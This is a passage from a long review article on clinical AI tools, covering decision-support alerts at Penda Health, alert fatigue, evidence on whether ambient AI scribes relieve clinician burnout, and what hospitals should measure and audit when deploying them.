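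Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random, and compared nearly 40,000 visits. During the first month, 35% to 40% of these clinicians' visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as for clinicians whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group.

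In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed the records without knowing which group they came from. In the first month, they had made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was the same throughout, so much of the gain seems to have come from getting clinicians to act on its alerts.

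Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues believe the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but part of the drop may have come from learning to write notes that satisfied the software. Their notes did get longer, and visits took about three and a half minutes more. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, and one described getting a red alert for incomplete treatment when the patient needed only a single immediate dose.

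Penda was also a favourable setting for alerts. The study's figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits conducted without the tool. When errors are that common, even a moderately accurate alert will often be right. In a clinic where errors were rare, a larger share of the same model's alerts would be false alarms.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

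In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

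Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Reviewers rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher with the tool. Median visit length was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the rollout mostly disappeared.

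The trial's most useful evidence about attention comes from 1,000 red alerts that Kenyan family physicians reviewed. The reviewers judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

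At Penda the advice was usually good, and reviewers judged most failures to follow it in full to be mistakes. Researchers found the reverse for allergy alerts, which were often unhelpful and which doctors were usually right to override. It is unclear whether fatigue caused the failures at Penda, because the reported results don't show whether responses got worse over time. Clinicians may have lacked time, disagreed with the advice, or been unable to persuade the patient. Unlike the rollout, the trial also added no incentives to use the tool.

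GPT-4o is well behind today's models. A newer model would probably catch more problems, but it could improve the red alerts only a little, because 92% of them were already appropriate. The larger gain would have to come from clinicians acting on those alerts.

### When the scribe starts to prompt

Ambient scribes began by writing notes after the visit, when there was nothing to interrupt. Medical Economics reported in March 2026 that most scribes now also suggest billing codes and flag care gaps, such as an overdue test. ASPE, the US health department's planning office, describes tools that suggest diagnoses and medication orders after the visit.

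Some products do this while the patient is still in the room. DeepScribe, a scribe company, advertises prompts that appear in real time when a conversation has not met the requirements for an HCC code, a type of diagnosis code that Medicare uses to pay private insurers more for sicker patients. Glass Health's tool lists possible diagnoses during the conversation, according to the teaching page *Ambient AI Tools*. An opinion piece in HIT Consultant (August 2026) describes vendors building systems that would detect when a diabetic patient is not on a statin, a cholesterol drug, and prepare the order for the doctor to sign.

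Evidence on how clinicians respond to these prompts is much harder to find than descriptions of the products. Research on older alerts suggests both a benefit and a risk.

A scribe could prevent some false alarms because it has information that older rules lacked. If a patient mentions that she had her flu vaccine at a pharmacy last week, the scribe could cancel the reminder before the doctor sees it. False alarms of this kind probably explained the one declining reminder in New York. A scribe could likewise drop the warfarin warning if it picked up the doctor arranging a blood test. But scribes work mainly from sound, so they could also create new false alarms. A doctor who examines a diabetic patient's feet without describing it aloud might get a prompt that the foot examination is missing.

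Prompts could also undo part of what scribes have achieved. The share of the visit that the clinicians in Singapore spent looking at the patient rose by about seven percentage points when they stopped typing, and a prompt on the monitor gives them a reason to look away again. Holding prompts until the end of the visit would protect the conversation, but Penda found that clinicians struggle to use advice once they have explained the plan. A code suggestion can wait until the patient has gone, but a warning about chest pain has to appear during the visit.

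Unlike safety alerts, billing prompts earn the hospital money when doctors accept them. Raising an outpatient visit by one billing level might bring in $10 to $40, according to HLTH (2026). HIT Consultant cites a survey in which only 8% of organisations that adopted scribes had recovered their costs within a year. A hospital that has not recovered its costs has a reason to keep billing prompts on even if doctors find them distracting.

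Many conversations probably omit something that a billing code requires, so a prompt to add it would often be correct, which makes it harder to argue against. But it would still take the doctor's attention, possibly just before a more important warning.

### When more prompts cancel the gain

Better models should reduce alert fatigue when they replace poor alerts and the total number of alerts falls. In the earlier example, raising specificity from 90% to 98% cut the alarms per 1,000 patients from 114 to 36, with no more ill patients missed. Doctors would then have more reason to take each alarm seriously.

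A hospital could use that improvement to add alerts for other conditions. Suppose it installs five alerts as good as the improved one, each for a different illness that affects 2% of patients. Together they produce about 178 alarms, 80 of them correct. The share of correct alarms is still 45%, but the alarms interrupt doctors more often than the single poor alert did.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on why doctors ignore alerts. If they respond mainly to how often alerts are right, the five new alerts are a clear improvement, since they find five times as many ill patients. If the number of alerts also matters, as the New York results suggest, each extra alert makes doctors a little less likely to act on the others. Five alerts would interrupt only about one visit in six. Twenty-eight would add an average of one alarm per visit, but the New York clinics used more than 90 different reminders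 each year.

In the New York estimate, each additional reminder per visit multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.7, so two more would cut it by about half. If the same held for AI prompts, adding two per visit would roughly cancel the gain from a better model that made doctors twice as likely to accept each alert. The figure for AI prompts could be quite different, since the estimate comes from comparing clinicians who used a much older system.

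Penda accepted this trade-off when it stopped showing red alerts for some real gaps in patients' histories. A hospital that buys alerts to raise its income will find it harder to switch off those that are correct but not worth an interruption.

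## Burnout and what relieves it

A doctor who dismisses alerts all day and finishes notes at night may become exhausted by her work and detached from her patients. Researchers call this burnout, and relieving it has become one of the main arguments for ambient scribes. Clinicians who get a scribe often report much less burnout, even though most save only a few minutes a day.

### Why burnout rates differ so much

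Burnout has no agreed diagnosis, so researchers identify it by a score on a questionnaire. Brisson (2025), in *On the vis inertiæ within burnout research*, calls these methods arbitrary. He was responding to a review in which estimates of burnout among orthopaedic surgeons ranged from 15% to 90%.

The most common burnout questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a sense of accomplishment. Some researchers count a doctor as burnt out if at least one of the three scores is abnormal, others require two, and others require all three. *Physician burnout in the Eastern Mediterranean region*, a meta-analysis, put the rate at 35.6% under the first rule, 41.6% under the second and 24.5% under the third. Within one group of doctors, the second rate could not be higher than the first, because anyone with two abnormal scores also has at least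 one, so the studies must have differed in more than their definitions.

Studies of scribes mostly use shorter questionnaires. One popular version is a single question with five answers, from no symptoms to complete burnout. Researchers usually count clinicians as burnt out if they pick the third answer ("I am beginning to burn out") or a worse one. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that 51.9% of clinicians were burnt out by this rule before they got a scribe, while 18.4% picked the fourth or fifth answer.

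### Burnout after the pandemic

The American Medical Association publishes burnout figures from two surveys. *Measuring and addressing physician burnout* gives results from a long-running national survey, and *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain* gives results from a separate survey of health systems that chose to take part.

| Year | National survey | Participating health systems |
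|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 45.5% | – |
| 2014 | 54.4% | – |
| 2017 | 43.9% | – |
| 2020 | 38.2% | – |
| 2021 | 62.8% | – |
| 2023 | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 2024 | – | 43.2% |
| 2025 | – | 41.9% |

The largest change in burnout came between 2020 and 2021, and the pandemic is a much more likely cause than software. Telemedicine and patient messages also grew at that time, so EHR work may have contributed. But messages kept increasing after 2021 while burnout fell.

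Scribes can't explain most of the recent improvement. Burnout had fallen by 17.6 percentage points by 2023, when few doctors had a scribe. From 2024 to 2025, as scribes spread quickly, it fell by only 1.3 points. The health systems in the newer survey may be unusual, since an organisation that measures burnout is probably trying to reduce it.

### How much of it comes from the EHR

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the report of a pilot in Hawaii, cites a survey in which 75% of clinicians said the EHR contributed to their burnout, as well as research linking burnout to software that is hard to use. Olson and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians who spent more time on documentation were more likely to be burnt out, to cut their hours or to leave.

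Most of this evidence is correlational. The same doctor usually rates both the software and her own exhaustion, and being exhausted may lead her to rate the software lower. Evening work could cause burnout, but a burnt-out doctor may work more slowly and have more notes to finish in the evening. Understaffing could also explain the link between message volume and burnout, since a clinic short of nurses leaves more messages for the doctor, and the shortage would be stressful even without them.

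When the AMA asked physicians what made their jobs stressful, common answers were ineffective EHRs, too few staff, excessive administrative tasks and leaders who were not open or supportive (Berg, 2026, *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*). Little control over one's schedule could also matter, and it may make the same amount of EHR work feel worse.

Differences between specialties suggest that EHR time alone is a poor guide to burnout. Olson and colleagues cite research that ranks infectious diseases and haematology among the specialties that spend the largest share of the working day on EHR tasks. In the AMA's 2025 figures, infectious disease doctors had the lowest burnout rate of any specialty listed, at 23.3%, while haematologists and oncologists had one of the highest, at 49.3%.

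Taking away some EHR work is a better way to find out whether it causes burnout. Trials of scribes do this for note-writing. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes a smaller test for messages, in which 162 physicians used AI-drafted replies for five weeks. Their scores for work exhaustion and task load fell, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have caused the improvement.

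### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial that randomized when each of 66 clinicians got an AI scribe. The clinicians worked in outpatient clinics run by UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. They started in three waves, in weeks 1, 7 and 13, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Those still waiting served as the comparison group. The trial ran from August to March, so any exhaustion from the winter flu season would show up in both groups.

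The ambient AI scribe lowered clinicians' combined score for exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. That is a drop of about 18% from the starting average of 2.49. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

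Professional fulfilment, which covers how meaningful and satisfying the work feels, rose by only 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) reports a P value of 0.04, which would usually count as significant. But the trial split the usual 5% risk of a false positive between two main outcomes, so each needed a P value below 0.025. Fulfilment may still have improved slightly. Removing a chore could make a job less tiring without making it much more rewarding.

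Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. After-hours work fell by 30 minutes, but without the top 3% of observations, the drop was 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* says that documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day, but this seems to be the figure for after-hours work.

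The trial was better designed than most, and clinicians completed 99.7% of its surveys, but the data are not "indisputable", as UW Health's chief medical information officer calls them in the same announcement. Everyone knew who had the scribe, and clinicians who had signed up for a new tool and then waited 12 weeks for it might have rated those weeks more harshly. All 66 were also willing to use a scribe, so the result may not apply to colleagues who would rather not use one.

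The UCLA trial found lower exhaustion too, though less precisely.

### Two products at Duke

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomly assigned 160 volunteers at Duke to start with one of two scribes and then switch to the other. The 136 who answered the surveys reported less burnout, personal and work-related, with both products.

The randomised comparison was between the two products, not between having a scribe and having none, so the fall in burnout is a before-and-after result. Clinicians spent 3.2 fewer minutes a day on notes with the second product than with the first, and they liked it more, but their burnout scores were similar with both.

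### Six health systems and a pilot in Hawaii

The most widely quoted result is from Olson and colleagues, who found that the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with Abridge's AI scribe. By a stricter definition of burnout, it fell from 18.4% to 12.2%. The study covered 263 volunteers in six American health systems, but one system did not ask about burnout, so these figures come from fewer than 200 of them.

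The paper also describes the result as 74% lower odds of burnout, but odds calculated directly from the two percentages fell by about 41%. The 74% figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the change for an individual clinician, and such models give larger changes in odds when people differ widely from one another.

The study had no comparison group, and only 60.3% of the clinicians who enrolled completed both surveys. If the rest had no change in burnout, the average fall would be about eight points instead of 13. The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge distributed them for five of the six systems. The questions in the second survey also began with "With Abridge", which reminded clinicians that they were rating Abridge.

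The Hawaii pilot used the same product. It recruited 80 clinicians, 79 of whom finished. Burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6% after three months, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The nine-point fall in the Hawaii pilot is not far from the 13-point fall in the other study, and the pilot was too small to rule out the larger figure. The pilot's analysis also used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same people answered both times. A test that matched each clinician's two answers might have detected a smaller change. The pilot is better read as an uncertain result than as evidence that scribes don't help.

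Other before-and-after studies found that burnout fell by 7 to 26 points. The meta-analysis combined three studies, including the one by Olson and colleagues, and estimated that scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.25 to 0.86). It rates the certainty as low. The predicted effect at a new hospital ranges from a 94% reduction in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase, which is too wide to be of much use.

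### More relief than the minutes explain

Something other than saved time probably helps relieve clinicians' burnout. At Duke, the faster product did not reduce burnout more. At UCLA, physicians using DAX saved no measurable time on notes but reported at least as much relief as those using Nabla. This is not a strong test, because the differences in time were small in both trials.

Lower cognitive load is one possible source of relief. In the six-system study, clinicians' ratings of how demanding they found their notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10. In Hawaii, ratings of feeling rushed fell from 14.6 to 6.1 out of 20. Work that feels easier may be less tiring, even if checking the drafts takes nearly as long as writing the notes. This relief should still be present after 12 months, because every visit would remain easier. It would shrink if checking proved tiring, but none of the 21 studies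 in the meta-analysis measured how much effort checking takes.

Doctors may also be relieved to stop dividing their attention, since typing while a patient cries can feel like doing two jobs badly. Clinicians in the six systems rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 6.5 out of 10 before the scribe and 8.6 with it. Those in Hawaii also gave themselves higher ratings, though their patients' listening scores hardly changed.

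If divided attention is the main problem, relief at 12 months should be greatest among doctors who used to type during visits, and the Dutch general practitioners who barely typed should gain little. We might also expect doctors to find their work more rewarding, so the small change in fulfilment in Wisconsin is weak evidence against this explanation.

If novelty and selection explain the relief from burnout, it should fade within a year and be weaker among colleagues who get the scribe later. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. Volunteers also tend to like new technology.

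The evidence so far doesn't show the benefit fading much. In Wisconsin, the effect did not change noticeably over 24 weeks. In a children's hospital study included in the meta-analysis, which followed 84 clinicians for six months, burnout fell from 54.9% before the scribe to 33.3%. Everyone in the Wisconsin trial had volunteered, so selection can't explain the difference between its groups, but it could make scribes look better than they would in a whole hospital. In pilots at Mass General Brigham and Emory, a few clinicians said the scribe added one to two hours of work a day, according to Medical Economics. Clinicians with that experience will probably stop using it.

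Finally, clinicians may overstate their relief because they know they have a scribe and want to keep it. They tend to overestimate the time they save. In Hawaii, the number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on the EHR outside clinic fell from 25 to six, but frequent users' logs showed no significant drop in evening work.

If clinicians report less burnout because they want to keep the tool, their scores would still be good at 12 months as long as they still wanted it, so another questionnaire can't show whether the relief is real. Data on resignations, sick leave and cuts in working hours would be more convincing, because doctors are unlikely to stay in a job just to please the people who bought the software.

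Lower cognitive load probably explains a good part of the relief, since it fits both the large drop in task load and the weak link between relief and time. Biased answers probably make the effect look larger than it is. The Wisconsin trial makes novelty look less likely as the main cause, but 24 weeks is too short to rule it out.

### One year later

Hardly any studies have followed burnout for a year. Those in the meta-analysis typically lasted 8 to 12 weeks. Kaiser Permanente's one-year follow-up, cited in the Hawaii paper, found that scribes had saved 15,700 hours of documentation, but that figure doesn't measure burnout.

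The closest evidence comes from a pilot of ambient scribes at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group where burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days. The group's *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout* (2025) said researchers would check whether such gains later levelled off or reversed. Holbrook, You and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Burnout Improvements One Year After System-Wide Rollout of Ambient Documentation Technology*, surveyed clinicians with active licences a year after the group made scribes available throughout its system.

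Clinicians who said they used the scribe more were less likely to be burnt out. The survey divided use into six levels, and each step up was associated with 12% lower odds of burnout (interval 1% to 21%). This implies that the odds at the highest level were roughly half those at the lowest.

Despite the title, the survey does not show that an improvement lasted. It was anonymous and ran only once, so the researchers could not compare anyone's answers over time. Only 683 of 3,670 licence-holders gave complete responses, and the survey left out clinicians who had given up their licence. The analysis also did not adjust for specialty or workload. Heavy use may relieve burnout, but burnt-out doctors may also have less patience for learning a new tool. The finding is consistent with lower cognitive load bringing lasting relief, but selection could also produce it.

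### If the schedule fills up

No published trial seems to have tested how burnout changes when a hospital gives clinicians a scribe and then requires more visits. Clinicians at the five academic centres did about half a visit more per week without being required to.

Whether the relief would last if clinicians saw more patients depends on where it comes from. The 22 minutes that Wisconsin clinicians saved on notes would roughly cover one more appointment a day, but not the messages, orders and test results that come with it. One extra patient would therefore use up any relief that came from spare time. Relief that came from easier visits might survive a modest increase, because clinicians rated their notes as more than a third less demanding, while a seventeenth patient adds about 6% to a day of 16.

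However, a target also takes away some of a doctor's control over her day, which may be stressful in itself. Clinicians in the six-system study showed limited willingness to take on more work. With the scribe, they were slightly more willing to fit in one urgent patient, but the number of extra patients they thought they could see in a session stayed at about 2.2.

A hospital may be able to pay for AI scribes without adding visits. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say cut costs by $4.4 million. A hospital that never paid for human scribes can't save money this way, so it may be more tempted to add visits.

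## What to measure when an AI tool is deployed in clinics

A hospital needs to check whether an AI scribe's notes are accurate. An accuracy score compares a draft with the transcript of the visit and counts the statements that are missing, wrong or unsupported. It doesn't show whether doctors catch the errors or whether having a scribe changed the visit.

### What note-quality scales capture

Note-quality scales cover more than errors. With the standard one, the 2012 Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a clinician rates a note on nine qualities, such as how thorough, organised and succinct it is. Clinicians can disagree widely about the same note. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes, each rated twice, in which the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07, barely better than chance.

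Researchers at Suki, an AI scribe company, argue in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* that the PDQI-9 also fails to detect significant errors and omissions. Suki has a commercial interest in how customers judge scribes, but the criticism is plausible because a note can be brief, tidy and easy to follow and still give the wrong dose.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9, which adapts an earlier quality instrument to text written by language models. Raters judge whether a summary cites its sources and is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and free of stigmatising language. Invented statements lower the accuracy score, and omissions lower the thoroughness score. Physicians took about ten minutes per summary, so rating 100 summaries a month would take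 them nearly 17 hours.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate summaries on the PDSQI-9. The model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, and its agreement with physicians was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. That figure compares the median of seven model runs with the median of seven physicians, so a single run would probably match a single physician less closely. The PDSQI-9 is meant for summaries of several past visits, so a hospital should first check that it works on scribe notes, which cover one visit, before using it to rate them.

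Clinicians' satisfaction with notes is a poor substitute for measuring omissions and unsupported statements. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compared AI judges' findings with the one-to-five ratings that clinicians had given 1,446 notes in ordinary use. Notes with the top rating still left out about 21% of the facts of the case, and about 6% of their sentences had no support. A top rating evidently doesn't mean that a note is complete, though some of the omitted facts may not have belonged in it.

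### An accurate note of a worse visit

An AI scribe can make a visit worse even if the note is perfect. For example, a 62-year-old woman might come in about dizziness and mention that she now has to stop halfway when she carries her grandson upstairs. Suppose her doctor used to type such remarks, and typing this one would have prompted the doctor to ask about breathlessness. With the scribe running, the doctor nods and goes back to the dose of the blood pressure tablets.

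An AI scribe's draft note may correctly record a patient's dizziness, new dose and remark about the stairs, and the doctor may sign it because every sentence is true. The note would score full marks against the transcript because it includes everything relevant that was said. But nobody asked about breathlessness, and the patient may have heart trouble that nobody is looking into. Without the scribe, the doctor might also have missed the remark while typing, so only a comparison of visits with and without the scribe could show which is safer.

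Experts' ratings of one drafting tool suggest that good notes don't always lead to good decisions. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) describes a project called Y-KNOT in which experts rated most AI drafts positively, but judged that about one in six of the drafts for pre-anaesthetic assessments would negatively affect clinical decisions. These are opinions about the drafts, and nobody measured patient outcomes.

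Klang (2026) argues that evaluations should also track what happens to a note after the doctor signs it, because colleagues copy it, coders use it for billing and other AI tools summarise it. A hospital could take some of the errors that auditors found in signed notes and search the same patients' records for those errors three months later.

### Ten effects to measure

The table lists the effects on attention and workload that a hospital should measure alongside accuracy. The costs are rough estimates and exclude setup work.

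| Effect | How to collect it | Main cost | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on notes, in the whole EHR and after hours | Audit logs, with the same counting rule before and after launch | An analyst's time | Logs can miss the reading of drafts, and editing in a separate phone app leaves no trace in the EHR |
| Gaze | Observers or cameras time how long the clinician looks at the patient | About 100 hours of observation for 520 visits | Clinicians look up more when someone is watching, and sharing the screen with a patient counts as lost eye contact |
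| Patient-reported listening | Standard questions in the survey that the hospital already sends | Little per reply, but a small gain takes thousands of replies to detect | Few patients reply, most already give top marks, and staff can hint at the answer they want |
| Disclosure and refusal of recording | A count of refusals, and an anonymous question after the visit about whether the patient held anything back | Under a minute per visit | Clinicians who never ask for consent record no refusals |
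| Recall of the case | Questions about a few patients at the end of the day, with the notes closed | About ten minutes per clinician, plus someone to score the answers | Clinicians who expect the questions can rehearse |
| Detection of planted errors | Simulated visits followed by drafts that contain known errors | About an hour per clinician | People read more carefully when they know it is a test |
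| Appropriate responses to alerts | Logs of each response, with reviewers judging a sample against patients' charts | Several minutes of a reviewer's time per alert | A clinician can accept an alert and later reverse the change |
| Cognitive load | A short questionnaire after a clinic session | A few minutes per clinician | Clinicians who want to keep the tool may rate it generously |
| Burnout at 12 months | The same questionnaire before launch and a year later, with data on resignations and working hours | A few minutes per clinician, and a year's wait | The most exhausted clinicians may have left before the second survey |
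| Visit targets and billing | Appointment schedules, written targets and the billing codes for each visit | An analyst's time | Managers can press for more visits without writing it down, and higher codes can mean fuller records or inflated ones |

For alerts, the change from baseline matters more than the rate itself, because Ray and colleagues define alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses.

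A hospital could test whether an AI scribe makes patients disclose less by switching it on for randomly chosen visits, among patients who have agreed to it, and asking everyone anonymously whether they hid anything. Some patients won't admit it even anonymously. However, recording visits with and without the scribe to compare them may itself make patients hold back, and counting sensitive topics in the notes would be misleading because a scribe may write down remarks that a typing doctor would have left out.

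One session could test both memory and checking. Each clinician would see three actors playing patients, typing the notes for some and using the AI scribe for others, in random order. An hour later, she would write down what she remembered of each case without looking at the notes. She would then check a draft note for each visit, in which the researchers had planted an error such as a wrong drug or a missing allergy. The results would show whether clinicians remember less after using the scribe, and whether those who remember less also miss more errors.

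The drafts should include omissions as well as false statements, because finding an omission depends most on memory. Most drafts should contain no errors, or clinicians will learn to expect one in each, but this makes the test less efficient. If one draft in five contains an error, 40 clinicians who check five drafts each will see only 40 errors. If they catch half, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, which is narrow enough to show that checking is unreliable but too wide to detect a small decline. Nobody should plant errors in real patients' records.

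### Who gets the tool, and when

The fairest comparison gives the tool to clinicians chosen at random. Few hospitals can train everyone in the same week, so they can randomize the order in which clinicians start, as the Wisconsin trial did. Colleagues who are still waiting serve as the comparison group. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends this approach, known as a stepped-wedge design, for clinics that start one after another. Leung, Coristine and Benis point out in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that early pilots have often relied on volunteers instead.

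A staggered rollout is less useful for measuring slow effects. If the last group starts in week 13, no clinics without the tool remain for comparison at month 12, so a fall in burnout could be part of a national trend. To avoid this, some clinics would have to wait a full year, which is hard to justify to staff who want the scribe now. Comparing resignations with those at a similar hospital without a scribe would be a weaker substitute.

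The analysis should include everyone who received access, whether or not they used the tool. Suppose 100 clinicians get an AI scribe. Sixty keep using it and save two minutes a visit, while the other 40 save nothing and stop. The average saving is two minutes per visit among users, but only 1.2 minutes across all 100 clinicians. Comparing users with non-users would also attribute to the scribe any differences between the groups that existed before it was introduced.

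A hospital has to collect baseline measurements before launch. Analysts can often recover old audit logs, but they can't measure eye contact or memory afterward. UCLA Health uses patient surveys from the six months before its trial to adjust each physician's scores. Hospitals should send out workload questionnaires before announcing the AI scribe, so that excitement about it doesn't affect the answers.

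### Averages that hide a failure

An AI scribe can save time on average while slowing down visits with some patients. Suppose 90% of visits are in English and the scribe saves 1.5 minutes on each, but in the other 10% it makes so many mistakes that correcting them adds two minutes per visit. The average saving is still 1.15 minutes, and the hospital would report a success. Doctors who see the patients in that 10% would fall behind, and any errors they missed would affect those same patients.

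Current studies reveal little about how results differ by patients' language. *Beyond Time Saved* found that none of its six evaluations reported results by language. UCLA's analysis of patient surveys covers only visits in English. The Singapore hospital's scribe handles five languages, but 63 of the 78 visits that Tan and colleagues observed with it were in English, with 14 in Mandarin and one in Malay.

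*Beyond Time Saved* suggests testing each stage of an AI scribe separately to find out where it fails. The hospital would first compare the share of words the software gets wrong across languages and accents, then check whether it attributes speech to the right person, and finally count the clinical facts missing from the note. A problem with accents might call for different speech recognition software, while a second microphone might be enough if the software mixes up a patient's speech with her daughter's.

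Evaluations should also report results separately for each specialty. Psychiatrists and orthopaedic surgeons type different amounts and examine patients differently, so an average of the two would misrepresent both.

### Updates and a rule for withdrawal

Every update to the AI scribe's model can change the errors it makes, but hospitals may not know when the model has been updated. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products they tested, so they could record only the date of each note. A purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of updates. The hospital can then run the same set of recorded practice consultations through each new version and compare the notes with those from the old version. The hospital should keep the recordings private, because the vendor could otherwise tune the product to them.

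The vendor's figures are not enough, because they may be incomplete. Taylor and colleagues report that at the University of California, Davis, technical problems limited the vendor's note-by-note editing data to 960 of 7,545 notes. An independent audit also needs a record of what was said during the visit. Singapore's scribe stores no recordings, which protects patients' privacy but prevents auditors from checking signed notes against the conversation. A hospital could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few weeks.

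Before launch, the hospital should also decide what would make it withdraw the tool. It could suspend an AI scribe if auditors find serious errors more often in signed notes than in notes clinicians typed themselves, or if clinicians catch a fifth fewer planted errors than they did at the start. The exact limits matter less than setting them early. A year later, staff will be used to the AI scribe and the hospital may have let its human scribes go, so bad results will be easier to explain away.

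The rule should also specify how many notes the auditors must read. If they find no serious errors in 100 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a rate of 1%, they would need to read about 300 notes and find no serious errors.

Withdrawing the scribe is also safer if clinicians can still manage without it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask how care adapts when the scribe fails. A planned day without it every few months would show how well clinicians cope.

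### How many visits a gaze study needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a scribe increases eye contact by 7.4 percentage points, the gain in Singapore. In that study the share of the visit that clinicians spent looking at the patient varied from visit to visit with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The usual formula for the number of visits in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² ÷ 7.4² ≈ 93

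The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the study would detect a true gain of this size four times out of five.

This formula treats every visit as independent, but visits with the same clinician resemble one another. A doctor who tends to look at her screen will do so with most patients, so a tenth visit with her adds less information than a first visit with another clinician. If the correlation between visits with the same clinician is 0.2 and observers watch ten visits per clinician, the hospital has to multiply the number of visits by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about 260 visits, or 26 clinicians.

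Watching each clinician for longer helps surprisingly little.

| Visits observed per clinician | Visits per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167 | 34 |
| 10 | 260 | 26 |
| 20 | 446 | 22 |

With these assumptions, each group would need at least 19 clinicians, however many visits were observed for each clinician. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. With ten visits per clinician, the hospital would need about 177 visits per group if the correlation were 0.1 and about 428 if it were 0.4, so it should estimate the correlation from its own baseline data before deciding the size of the study.

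Tan and colleagues found a significant gain with only nine clinicians because they observed each one with and without the scribe. This removes the effect of lasting differences between clinicians. With this design, the formula gives about 74 visits with the scribe and 74 without, which seven or eight clinicians could supply if each contributed ten visits of each type. But this calculation assumes that the scribe helps everyone equally, and in Singapore the gains varied a lot. A hospital would do better to include 15 or 20 clinicians from different specialties and randomly choose which clinic sessions use the scribe.

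If clinicians with access use the scribe in only a third of visits, as at UCLA, the average gain across all visits shrinks from 7.4 points to about 2.5, and the study needs nine times as many visits, or more than 2,300 per group. A study of gaze should therefore recruit clinicians who agree to use the scribe whenever the patient consents. It would then measure how the scribe affects eye contact when clinicians use it, and the hospital could use the analysis by access to find out how often clinicians with access use it.

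### What official guidance asks for

Existing guidance covers accuracy and safety better than attention. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe how a tool fits into the work, how people use it and how safety is monitored. *Beyond Time Saved* applies parts of DECIDE-AI to AI scribes because they, like decision support tools, change while people are using them, but it leaves out the guideline's focus on diagnostic accuracy. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting and doesn't require hospitals to measure anything.

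England has the most detailed guidance on AI scribes. In January 2026, NHS England launched a registry of 19 suppliers that self-certify that they meet standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection (NHS England, 2026). A place on the registry is not an endorsement. NHS England checks only that suppliers' submissions are complete, according to its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, revised in July.

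The guidance leaves much of the evaluation to hospitals and clinics. They must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and audit the notes. They should also collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, confirm that the product works for people with different accents, and watch for groups of patients who hesitate to seek care because they oppose being recorded. Few published studies have looked for this hesitation, since counts of refusals don't include patients who stay away.

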